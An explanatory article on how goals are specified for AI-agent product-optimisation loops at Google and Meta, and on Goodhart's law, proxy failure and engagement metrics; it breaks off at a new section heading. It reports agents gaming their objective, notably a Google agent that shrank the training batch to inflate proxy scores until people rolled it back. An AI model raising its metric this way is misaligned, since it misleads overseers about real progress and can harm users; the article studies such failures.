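# Specifying the objective for an automated product-optimisation loop: single metrics, guardrails and experience criteria

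## What an automated product-optimisation loop is and how it is given a goal

An automated product-optimisation loop is a system that repeatedly proposes changes to a software product, tests them, and keeps those that score well, with little or no human work per cycle. The testing part is old, but in 2026 Google and Meta described systems in which AI agents (programs built around a large language model that write code and operate other software) also generate the changes, build them and select the good ones. People still have to give such a system its goal. In the published cases, they give it a short list of metrics and perhaps a line about what must not get worse.

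### A/B tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The control group gets the existing version and the treatment group gets the changed one. Suppose a web shop wants to know whether a shorter checkout form brings more sales. It sends 10,000 visitors to the old form and 10,000 to the new one. In the control group, 500 people (5.0%) buy something, compared with 570 (5.7%) in the treatment group. Two groups of this size would differ a little by chance, so the shop computes a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. It runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Zero lies outside that range, so the shop calls the gain statistically significant and adopts the new form. With only 1,000 visitors in each group and the same two rates, the interval would run from about −1.3 to +2.7 points.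 That range includes zero, so the shop could not tell whether the new form increased sales.

Random assignment lets the shop attribute the difference to the form. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, gives an example of how observation alone misleads. Office 365 subscribers who see error messages and crashes cancel less often than others. Heavy users run into more of these problems and also have more reason to stay, so the pattern does not mean that crashes make people keep their subscriptions.

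Before the test starts, the company has to choose the score that will decide it, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the overall evaluation criterion. The score should move within the week or two that an experiment lasts, and the company should have grounds to believe that raising it causes long-term success. Profit doesn't meet the second condition, since a price rise lifts profit now but may drive customers away later. Revenue has a similar flaw. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could raise revenue by filling the page with ads, so it weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user. In 2012 a Bing developer tested longer ad headlines, an idea that had sat in the backlog for more than six months. Within hours an automatic alarm went off because revenue looked too high to be real. The gain was genuine, at 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures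 of user experience held up.

Bing gets a win of that size once every few years, though it runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved their target metric, and in heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google the share is nearer 10–20%. The commercial case for automating the work is that when most ideas fail, a company that can test more of them finds more good ones.

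### The steps of the loop and its vocabulary

An automated product-optimisation loop proposes a change, builds it, tests it, keeps or discards it, and starts again. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) sets out one such loop as an algorithm. It runs at Google and works on a retrieval model, the part of a recommender system that picks candidate items from a large catalogue. One agent proposes an idea, a second criticises it, and a third edits a separate copy of the code, making one change at a time. The system then trains the altered model and scores it. If the main score beats the best so far by more than a small margin and the secondary scores stay above a threshold, the system commits the change, and the next round starts from there. Otherwise, it rolls the code back. The loop completed 41 experiments in about two days.

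All 41 ran offline, on recorded data. Only the final winner went into an online test (an A/B test on live users), where it raised the team's measure of user satisfaction by 3.77%. Offline tests are fast and need few resources, but they cannot measure how users react to the changed product.

The *goal* is what the operator of a loop wants the product to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For an app that sells recipes and meal plans, the goal might be that subscribers cook good dinners more often. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the operator uses in place of the goal, such as the number of recipes a subscriber opens. The *primary outcome* is the quantity the operator tells the loop to increase, which could be the number of recipes opened or the share of subscribers who renew after three months.

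A *guardrail* is a metric that the loop need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated margin. For example, loading time may rise by at most 1%. An *experience criterion* is a condition on how the product treats its users. Usage data cannot show whether the condition is met, so the operator has to ask users, have reviewers examine the product, or apply a fixed rule, such as that cancelling may take no more steps than subscribing.

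### YouTube's self-evolving recommendation system

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Google for YouTube, the most fully documented one in production. The loop improves the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, and its agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's stated aim is long-term user satisfaction, which can be measured only in live use, where the data are delayed and noisy. That means the system cannot test every idea on real viewers, so the team split the work between a fast loop and a slow one.

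The offline agent runs the fast loop. It starts afresh every day and runs every five minutes to propose changes, launch training jobs, or score models that have finished training. The score is a proxy that the system can compute from logs, usually the model's loss, which measures how far its predictions were from what users did. A shared record, the Experiment Journal, stores every configuration with its offline score and any live results. The agent reads this record before proposing changes so that it can avoid the kinds of changes that scored well on the proxy but then failed with real users.

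The online agent runs the slow loop using north-star metrics, the slow, company-level measures by which a product team ultimately judges success. Once a day, it ranks all the candidates and selects the top few. Newly selected candidates are trained and receive a share of live traffic. Those that stay near the top keep collecting data, and those that drop out lose their traffic and machines. The agent then writes the live results into the journal, where both agents can read them the next day.

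Wang and colleagues write the problem as one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary model training:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝒟 for the logged data, and Φ for the configuration that engineers used to set by hand. The configuration includes the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the architecture of the network, and the definition of the reward, that is, the rule that turns a user's recorded behaviour into the score the model learns to predict. Training finds the weights that minimise the loss for a given Φ. The outer problem is to choose Φ itself:

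$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

The goal is to find the configuration whose trained model does best on the north-star metrics ℳ while some quantity 𝒢 stays within the limit C. The problem is split into two levels because training alone is not enough. A model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while its users grow less satisfied. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it is made a target.

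The only example that Wang and colleagues give for the constraint 𝒢 is training cost, so in that example the inequality protects Google's computing budget. The constraint also seems a natural place to protect users. An operator could use it to limit complaints or late-night viewing, but somebody would have to think of that and write it in. The objective is also incomplete, because ℳ stands for several metrics, which have no single "maximum" until someone decides how to trade one against another.

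### How the goal reaches the agent

The agents receive their goal as a prompt in ordinary English with slots for the details, not as these equations. The offline agent's task is to propose changes that minimise the offline metric while maximising a list of online metrics "in order of importance". The online agent's task is to rank the configurations it expects to do best on the same ordered list. Its prompt also has a short "Guardrails" section with one sample line, "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". The published templates replace the metrics' names with numbers.

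This specification leaves a lot open. Ranking the metrics by importance does not settle what the agent should do with a change that slightly raises the first metric but greatly lowers the second. A strict reading always favours the first metric, while a looser one leaves the language model to choose an exchange rate that nobody has written down. The guardrail appears only in the online agent's task, so the offline agent can spend a whole day on candidates that would break it. Those candidates should be stopped when a language model that has read the instruction ranks them, or afterwards when the engineers review the results.

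The loop can revise part of its own goal. Wang and colleagues divide the offline agent's work among three personas, which are versions of the agent with their own instructions and tools. The optimiser and architecture personas change how the model learns, and the loss measures whether they succeeded. The reward persona changes what the model learns to predict. The loss can't be used to judge those changes, because predicting only clicks is an easier task than predicting both clicks and satisfaction, and so produces a lower loss.

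The reward persona instead queries the user logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing a video and watching for longer, and drafts a new reward from what it finds. It then checks whether the predictions of a model trained on that reward track a separate quantity. The paper's example is their correlation with "long watches", views that last beyond a set duration. The paper states the formal problem in terms of satisfaction, but the persona's stated objective is to find signals that predict *engagement*, the recorded use of a product. The persona can draw on roughly one hundred signals and combinations, including survey answers, so users' opinions can form part of the reward, but no condition requires those opinions to stay favourable.

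### Results and the people who remain

Wang and colleagues report live results for two parts ("surfaces") of YouTube that the model serves. For each, they give one metric for YouTube as a whole and one for the surface itself, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Surface | What the agent changed | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Optimiser: switch to RMSprop | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
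| First | Optimiser: training 4× faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| First | Optimiser: training a further 2× faster | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| First | Architecture: gated path | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| First | Architecture: refined activation | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| First | Reward: new multi-objective formula | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
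| First | Reward: tuned parameters | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| Second | Optimiser: switch to FTRL | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| Second | Architecture: wide-and-deep model | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

The effects are small, as one would expect from a product that engineers have tuned for years, but the surface-level interval excludes zero in eight of the nine rows and the YouTube-level interval in six. A flat result was good enough for the two speed-ups because together they cut training time to an eighth. Manual launches on the same surface are a fairer comparison than zero, and on average the agents' improvements beat 64% of those from the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level one.

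The refined activation shows the limits of an ordered list. It gained 0.12% on its own surface, while the estimated effect on YouTube as a whole was slightly negative, though compatible with zero. Whether that is progress depends on how much a gain in one metric counts against a loss in the other. Because Google has not named the metrics, outsiders cannot tell whether the new reward made people more satisfied or only kept them watching.

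The larger change is in pace. The human workflow produced 1 to 10 experiments a week, and each took an engineer 1 to 10 hours. The agents run about 100 a week, and Wang and colleagues put the engineer's time per experiment at zero. These figures are only orders of magnitude. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Training each candidate model costs the same as before, so the total training cost grows with the number of models. In one case the agent took two weeks to find settings for four reward parameters that improved both metrics at once, which engineers had failed to do over several months.

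Engineers still give the offline agent its initial research idea and, at the end, review the metrics that the online agent has collected. Someone also has to fill in the prompt's slots for the metrics, their order and their limits. Wang and colleagues expect engineers' work to shift towards guardrails, ethical constraints and the long-term direction of the system.

### Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent and later loops

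Meta announced its own agent in March 2026. According to *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, the agent works on the models that rank ads on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It draws ideas from a database of past experiments and from a research component that looks for new optimisation strategies. It tests the ideas individually, combines the promising ones, and then develops the best as far as the compute budget allows. Since a training job can last days, the agent shuts itself down after launching one and resumes when the job ends.

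Meta states that the agent doubled average model accuracy over baseline across six models, and that three engineers now cover eight models, each of which used to need two engineers. The post does not define accuracy or give intervals, so the first figure is hard to compare with YouTube's. It also uses "guardrails" in a different sense, to mean limits on which code the agent may touch, how much computing it may use and when it must pause. None of these limits concerns the ads' effects on the people who see them. Engineers approve the plan and budget beforehand and give final approval afterwards.

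*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), written by many of the same people credited in that post, describes a very similar system in more detail, though it does not use the name REA. An engineer starts a session by specifying a model, an objective and an amount of compute, and can approve, change or stop the work between stages. EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (November 2026) summarised another post by Meta. According to the article, a change must improve predictive performance while staying within limits on things such as training or operating costs, and then show a significant gain in a live test. Engineers approve what ships. Meta still relies on specialists to adapt its highest-revenue models by hand because that gives the strongest results.

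Other industrial loops differ mainly in where people step in. *AgentX* (2026) describes a loop that tests its proposals in live experiments, while in *AutoLR* (2026) engineers decide what enters an A/B test. For now, such agents are better at refining existing methods than inventing new ones. *AutoRSE* (2026), an evaluation of agents in this role, found that they rarely improved the core algorithms, and that ideas from human experts or recent research produced improvements 13.35% larger than those from the agents' own ideas.

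All of these systems work on the models behind a product rather than on its buttons, prices or wording. This limits the effects of a badly chosen goal, since an agent that edits a ranking model cannot hide the cancel button. But it can still change what a very large number of people see.

### Why the wording matters more than in a team

A manager who asks a team to raise search volume does not need to add that the page should stay fast, because engineers know that slow pages annoy people and one of them will bring it up. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which agents improving the ranking of search suggestions did not raise this concern. In 31 days the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes. The resulting model raised search volume by 0.23% (±0.15) in a live test, but it also made the suggestions slower to appear, which worsened a guardrail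 metric. The agents' objective was a weighted sum of two prediction errors, 0.3 for clicks and 0.7 for what users did after the click, and did not include speed. Li and colleagues remark that an agent with a pure quality objective does not surface such trade-offs on its own. The team learned of the slowdown from the live test, which measured speed, after the agents' experiments had given no sign of it.

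An earlier version of the same system scored models on how well they predicted clicks. This objective gave too much credit for the easiest cases, in which users were navigating to an obvious result. Offline gains did not reliably carry over to live users, but the agents kept accumulating them until engineers identified the problem and rewrote the objective.

In a separate session of the Google retrieval system, Pan and colleagues saw an agent raise its score without improving the model. During training, the model learns to pick the right item from a batch of examples. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, which left fewer wrong answers to choose from. The task became easier and the proxy metrics rose. People noticed and rolled the change back. An engineer might have made the same change by accident, but one who knew what the metric was for would have had reason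 to distrust the gain.

Such gaps do more harm as the number of trials grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 200 raises the metric in a way nobody wanted. A team that runs 5 experiments a week will meet one about every 40 weeks, while a loop that runs 100 a week will meet one about every two weeks. The decision step will not filter these proposals out, because they raise the only metric it uses. Bing's alarm for suspiciously high revenue worked because a person then investigated, and a person can examine 5 results a week far more closely than 100.

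Language models contain a lot of information about what people want, which surely fills in some of what the prompt omits and may fill in much of it. But this information can only affect which changes the agent proposes and how it ranks them. In loops that keep or reject a change by comparing scores, such as those of Li and of Pan, it doesn't affect the decision to keep a change. Teams of people also pursue bad targets, so automated loops differ from them in degree.

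It is less clear how far the wording of a goal steers the agent's proposals. Wang and colleagues found that without explicit instructions their agent made only timid changes, such as suggesting a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, and that they had to tell it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. They also call it critical to address the agent as an expert engineer, but their own test of this is weak. Over six runs, the normalised loss (lower is better) averaged −0.84 with the expert framing and −0.52 without it, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. Removing the record of past experiments did far more damage, with a loss of +1.05. At Meta, Gao and colleagues swapped the underlying model and kept everything else fixed. A prompt with a stressful, competitive tone produced the largest improvement of any configuration with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, but the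 same tone made OpenAI's GPT-5 more cautious and wiped out most of its earlier gains. An operator who has tuned the wording of a goal on one model would therefore have to test it again on the next.

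## Why a measure stops tracking the goal when it is optimised

A metric can follow the goal closely in ordinary data and still be a poor thing to maximise. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 when discussing British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin later rephrased the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which is similar and may be older, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

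None of these sayings explains how the relationship between measure and goal breaks down or how much damage follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, but separating them is useful because a remedy for one may not work on another.

### Four mechanisms

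In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for error. Suppose a web shop tests 20 new checkout forms and adopts the one with the largest measured gain. Chance helps some forms and hurts others, and the winner is probably one that it helped, so sales after the launch will tend to fall short of the test result. The shop can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to combine the measured gain with what it knows about earlier changes. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) recommend launching the form only if the resulting estimate exceeds the cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for the error. A bigger test also reduces the error in measuring the metric, but it doesn't make the metric a better match for the goal. If some of the extra sales are purchases that customers regret, even a perfect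 count of sales overstates the value of the form.

The *extremal* variant appears when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship with the goal. On the recipe app, subscribers who open six recipes a week may well cook more than those who open two. A loop that keeps raising recipe opens will eventually produce subscribers who open 40, and they are more likely to be searching without success than cooking. Sometimes the operator has fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the observed range. In other cases the underlying process changes beyond some point, and even a perfect fit to the ordinary range would not predict the change.

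The *causal* variant arises when the operator optimises a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Subscribers who save many recipes may renew more often because keen cooks do both. If so, a loop that adds a screen making every new subscriber save five recipes will raise saves but not renewals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. The Google agent that shrank its training batch also raised the metric without improving what it was meant to measure.

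The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with goals of its own. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes an example at Amazon, where product teams choose what to test and the owner of each part of the site decides what launches. In Kessler's model, a team earns credit for the measured impact of its launches. If the owner takes the measurements at face value, the team benefits from splitting its traffic among many small, noisy tests. A noisy test is more likely to produce a large lucky result, and the unlucky ones do the team little harm because they never launch. Kessler also proves that, as the cost of a test falls towards zero, the team runs as many tests as it can and chooses the least ambitious ideas. Automated testing that lowers this cost would strengthen the incentive.

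The remedy Kessler studies is to score each test by its posterior mean, the best estimate of the true impact once one allows for noise:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average true impact of a change, σ² the variance of true impacts, and τ² the variance of the test's error. If μ is 0, σ is 1 and τ is 2, a measured gain of 5 counts as only 1. After one part of Amazon's site adopted this rule in 2024, teams ran about 15% fewer tests, the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler estimates that the value of testing still rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the scoring rule may not explain all of these effects. But on another part of the site that kept the old scoring, the number of tests rose and their precision barely changed.

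### Optimisation as selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the problem with a simple equation:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Every candidate change has a true value G, which is how far it advances the goal, and a score M on the metric. The discrepancy ξ is the difference between them. It includes chance variation in the test and real effects on the metric that do not advance the goal, such as accidental clicks. In this model, optimising means discarding all candidates that score below a threshold m, then raising m. A loop that tries 100 changes and keeps the best one selects roughly the top 1%.

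As the threshold rises, two quantities matter. The correlation between G and M among the remaining candidates shows whether the score can still tell a better change from a worse one. The average true value of those candidates, written E[G | M > m], shows whether the selection has paid off. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the two quantities to define four cases:

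| Case | Correlation of G and M among the selected | Average G of the selected | Consequence for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its highest possible value | Keep optimising |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its highest possible value | The score no longer ranks the top candidates, but they are all very good |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the highest | Beyond some point, a higher score is no guarantee of a better product |
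| Strong | No condition | Falls to its lowest possible value | A high enough score means a bad product |

Read literally, the definition of the weak case also covers the strong one. In their earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a less strict definition of the strong case. They call the effect strong as soon as the correlation among the top candidates turns negative, even if the average true value never drops to its minimum.

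### A worked example

Suppose G and ξ follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, so that the average candidate leaves the product no better and no worse. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is negative if changes with a high true value tend to have a low discrepancy. The expected true value of a candidate that scores m is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

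The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the metric, and the denominator is the variance of the metric. When c is zero, the fraction becomes a/(a+b), the factor in Kessler's scoring rule.

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it. That is enough to compare two products:

| Variances and covariance | Fraction | Best of 10 by M | Best of 100 by M |
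|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 1, c = 0 | 0.8 | M = 3.4, G = 2.8 | M = 5.6, G = 4.5 |
| a = 1, b = 4, c = −1.5 | −0.25 | M = 2.2, G = −0.5 | M = 3.5, G = −0.9 |

In the top row, the metric overstates every gain by a quarter, but more trials still produce a better product. In the bottom row, a loop that runs 100 trials reports a larger gain than one that runs 10, but does about 1.6 times as much harm.

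The fraction is negative exactly when c is less than −a. In the bottom row, each extra unit of true value comes on average with 1.5 units less discrepancy, so the metric falls by half a unit. The recipe app could plausibly behave like this, because better search lets subscribers find a dinner after opening two recipes, while cluttered results make them open eight. If such changes dominate the candidates, maximising the number of recipes opened makes the app worse.

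Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that, for normal variables, the outcome is benign even when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent. They assume that G varies more than ξ, so c can never fall below −a. The bottom row breaks this assumption, and its average G falls without limit as the threshold rises, which is their strong case.

In that row, G and M also have a correlation of about −0.35 before any selection. An operator could still have adopted the metric in good faith, because people usually look at the correlation across users. Subscribers who open more recipes may cook more, even though changes to the app that increase opens reduce cooking. A loop selects among changes, so the correlation across changes is the one that matters.

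### Heavy tails and dependence

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, a few values are far larger than the rest, as with personal incomes. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge discrepancy, so it gives almost no information about G.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. They prove that, as selection strengthens, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to that of candidates picked at random if the discrepancy's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. If the discrepancy's tail is very thin and the goal has no upper limit, the average rises without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal lies between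 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, the average true value first climbs and then drops sharply to where it began, so moderate selection gives a better result than extreme selection.

A high correlation offers less protection here than one might expect. For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than

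$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, the operator should be no more selective than taking about the top half. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and picking the best 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Normal discrepancies are far more forgiving. By the corresponding approximation for them, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. The rule for heavy tails is also too strict in some settings. When the goal itself followed a power law with a thinner tail than the discrepancy's, the correlation turned negative only at about one candidate in four million, in an example where the metric was almost perfect to begin with.

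As long as the goal and the discrepancy are independent, extreme selection does no worse than choosing changes at random. Most random changes are likely to fail, since most ideas fail even at Microsoft, but they are unlikely to ruin a product. This guarantee no longer holds when the goal and the discrepancy are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies occur mainly when G is close to zero, its minimum. As the threshold m rises, the average true value of the selected candidates shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a thinner tail. If k is 4, doubling the threshold cuts the average to an eighth. A thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, whereas under independence it improves the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with unlimited harm, even though the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same variance at every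 level of G.

We have some reason to expect this kind of dependence in products. Honest improvements to a subscription service probably raise the renewal rate a little at a time, while hiding the cancel button might raise it a lot. The largest gains would then come mostly from changes that work against users.

Dependence can also arise because a product changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The metric gives the user's original taste ten times its real weight, so it underestimates this drift. Across the 100,000 versions of the recommender they drew, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version achieved a true value of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the metric achieved 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this single toy model as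 compelling evidence about real systems, but its error is realistic because a two-week test cannot measure how tastes drift over a year.

### Attributes left out of the objective

A metric can also fail with no randomness at all, simply because it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this, which rests on five premises:

1. The operator cares about several attributes of the product, and more of each is better.
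2. The objective mentions only some of them.
3. All the attributes draw on a limited common resource, so lowering one frees room to raise another.
4. The optimiser pursues the same objective as far as it can go.
5. Pushing the product far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The first four premises imply that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum if the process settles. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. These premises alone allow the gains to be worth more than the losses, but the fifth rules this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation eventually pushes the product's true value below any given level, provided the omitted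 attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses by capping the sum of the four squares at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. The table puts illustrative numbers on this feed, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero and that the optimiser takes equally from both omitted attributes:

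| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the true value peaks midway and ends lower than it started. At the start, one unit of the shared resource adds seven times as much value when it goes to revenue as to diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value added per unit of resource an attribute's *sensitivity*, and in this example it falls as the attribute grows. They prove that small steps increase the true value as long as the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the optimiser wastes nothing. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. An operator who stopped there, or who rewrote the objective in time, would keep all the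 value gained up to that point.

The premise that the measure leaves something out almost certainly holds for real products, because nobody can list everything that matters about a product, let alone measure it. For example, the objective of Meta's search agents did not include speed, and their model made the suggestions slower.

The assumption that attributes compete for a shared resource is more doubtful. It holds for ads and posts, which compete for the same space and attention. But a bug fix can raise both sales and satisfaction, and a product with many such bugs can improve in every respect. The model also ignores cases where one attribute helps to produce another. If slow pages lose sales, a loop that maximises sales will tend to keep pages fast even if nobody specified speed. The attributes most at risk are therefore those whose loss does not lower the metric during the test, such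 as users' trust.

Real loops also stop well short of the limit. They have limited budgets, and the changes YouTube accepted were small. Engineers can also change the objective, as they did at Meta, whereas the theorem assumes it stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly revising the objective can guarantee improvement, but only if the optimiser does not change the world too quickly for people to react. A team that reviews its objective every quarter runs about 65 experiments between reviews at 5 a week, and about 1,300 at 100 a week.

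The fifth premise seems reasonable for most products. The first ad on a page brings in money and bothers few readers, while the tenth drives some of them away. How low an omitted attribute can fall depends on what stops it. Dissatisfied users can limit the fall by leaving, which eventually shows up in the usage data. This limit is much weaker when users cannot easily leave because their friends or files are on the service.

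The model understates the risk from automated loops in one respect. Its guarantee for small steps assumes that the optimiser worsens an omitted attribute only as far as the objective requires. An A/B test that measures only clicks does not enforce this. A change that adds 0.1% to clicks and doubles the loading time will pass, even if another version could have achieved the same gain without slowing the page. Harm can therefore begin long before the product runs out of changes that increase clicks without making anything else worse.

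### When a proxy works well enough

An experienced engineer might object that most metrics work. Bing's longer ad headlines raised revenue without harming the measures of user experience, and companies have improved their products for years by testing against imperfect numbers. AI systems can optimise a misspecified objective and produce an undesirable result, which is called *reward hacking*. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples are harmless and that designers can typically repair the objective.

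The mathematics supports this objection under fairly clear conditions. Optimising a proxy improves true value if candidates differ more in true value than in the discrepancy between the proxy and true value, and neither has heavy tails. It also does so if true value has the heavier tail and the discrepancy is independent of it. Limiting the amount of selection helps too. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, a very capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, but that restricting its capability by the right amount yields a valuable result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed improves during the first half of its optimisation for the same reason. A loop that makes small changes to a product with obvious flaws, using a metric that captures the worst of them, is probably in the range where optimising the metric improves the product.

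Little of the direct evidence about tails comes from product metrics. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Kwa and colleagues add that these errors are probably not independent of quality, so their favourable theorem may not apply.

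Kessler notes that the true impacts of product changes may have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Bing's record fits that description, with one enormous win every few years among thousands of small effects. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) argue that the best strategy for experiments depends on whether most gains come from typical changes or from rare, large successes. If rare successes dominate, a company should try many ideas. But Bing observes the heavy tail in the *metric*. The biggest wins are the company's most valuable changes if that tail comes from G, but the ones to distrust most if it comes from ξ.

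The operator can seldom tell these situations apart from the scores alone. A product with a = 1, b = 7 and c = −1.5 has a metric with a variance of 5, the same as the healthy product with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0. Both sets of scores follow the same bell curve, so more data on M would not reveal the difference. In both cases the best of 100 candidates scores about 5.6, but that candidate raises G by 4.5 in the healthy product and lowers it by about 0.6 in the other.

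Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can determine in advance which case applies, or where further optimisation starts to do harm, because the tail of the discrepancy depends on G and nobody can write G down. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a firm limit on optimisation. Their first claim seems right, but the default is harder to accept for a product loop. Not knowing the tail's shape is not evidence that it is heavy, and a loop that adjusts a ranking model has far fewer ways to go wrong than a general-purpose system.

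An operator can measure the goal, at least roughly and occasionally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, since a correlation in reference data provides only limited evidence. For the recipe app, that means taking changes the loop has accepted, asking subscribers in the treatment and control groups what they cooked that week, and checking whether the changes with the biggest gains in opens also led to more cooking. The operator would learn more about ξ from fifty such comparisons than from years of data on ordinary use, provided each survey is large enough to detect a difference. The comparisons would still cover only the kinds of change the loop has proposed so far.

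## Engagement and time on app as targets

Feeds and video apps usually optimise engagement, for good reasons. People mostly go back to things they value. Every visit also produces data, whereas few users ever answer a survey. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, put the difference in volume at orders of magnitude. This volume is useful when each experiment in the loop has to be judged within days. Engagement is also harder to fake than an opinion. A subscriber to the recipe app can praise the new vegetarian section in a survey and never open it again, but she can't record an hour of use without spending an hour in the app.

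The last point assumes what economists call *revealed preference*, which means that if someone could have had either A or B and took A, she prefers A. On this view, a user who spends another minute in an app prefers it to everything else she could be doing, so a change that adds minutes has made the app better for her. The inference fails if people do things they would rather not do. It also fails if they need the extra time to get what they came for, as when a bug that worsened Bing's results made people search more.

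Kleinberg and colleagues compare the first problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest is enjoying them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it. Similarly, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but mistakenly judges their happiness by their behaviour.

### Two selves in one session

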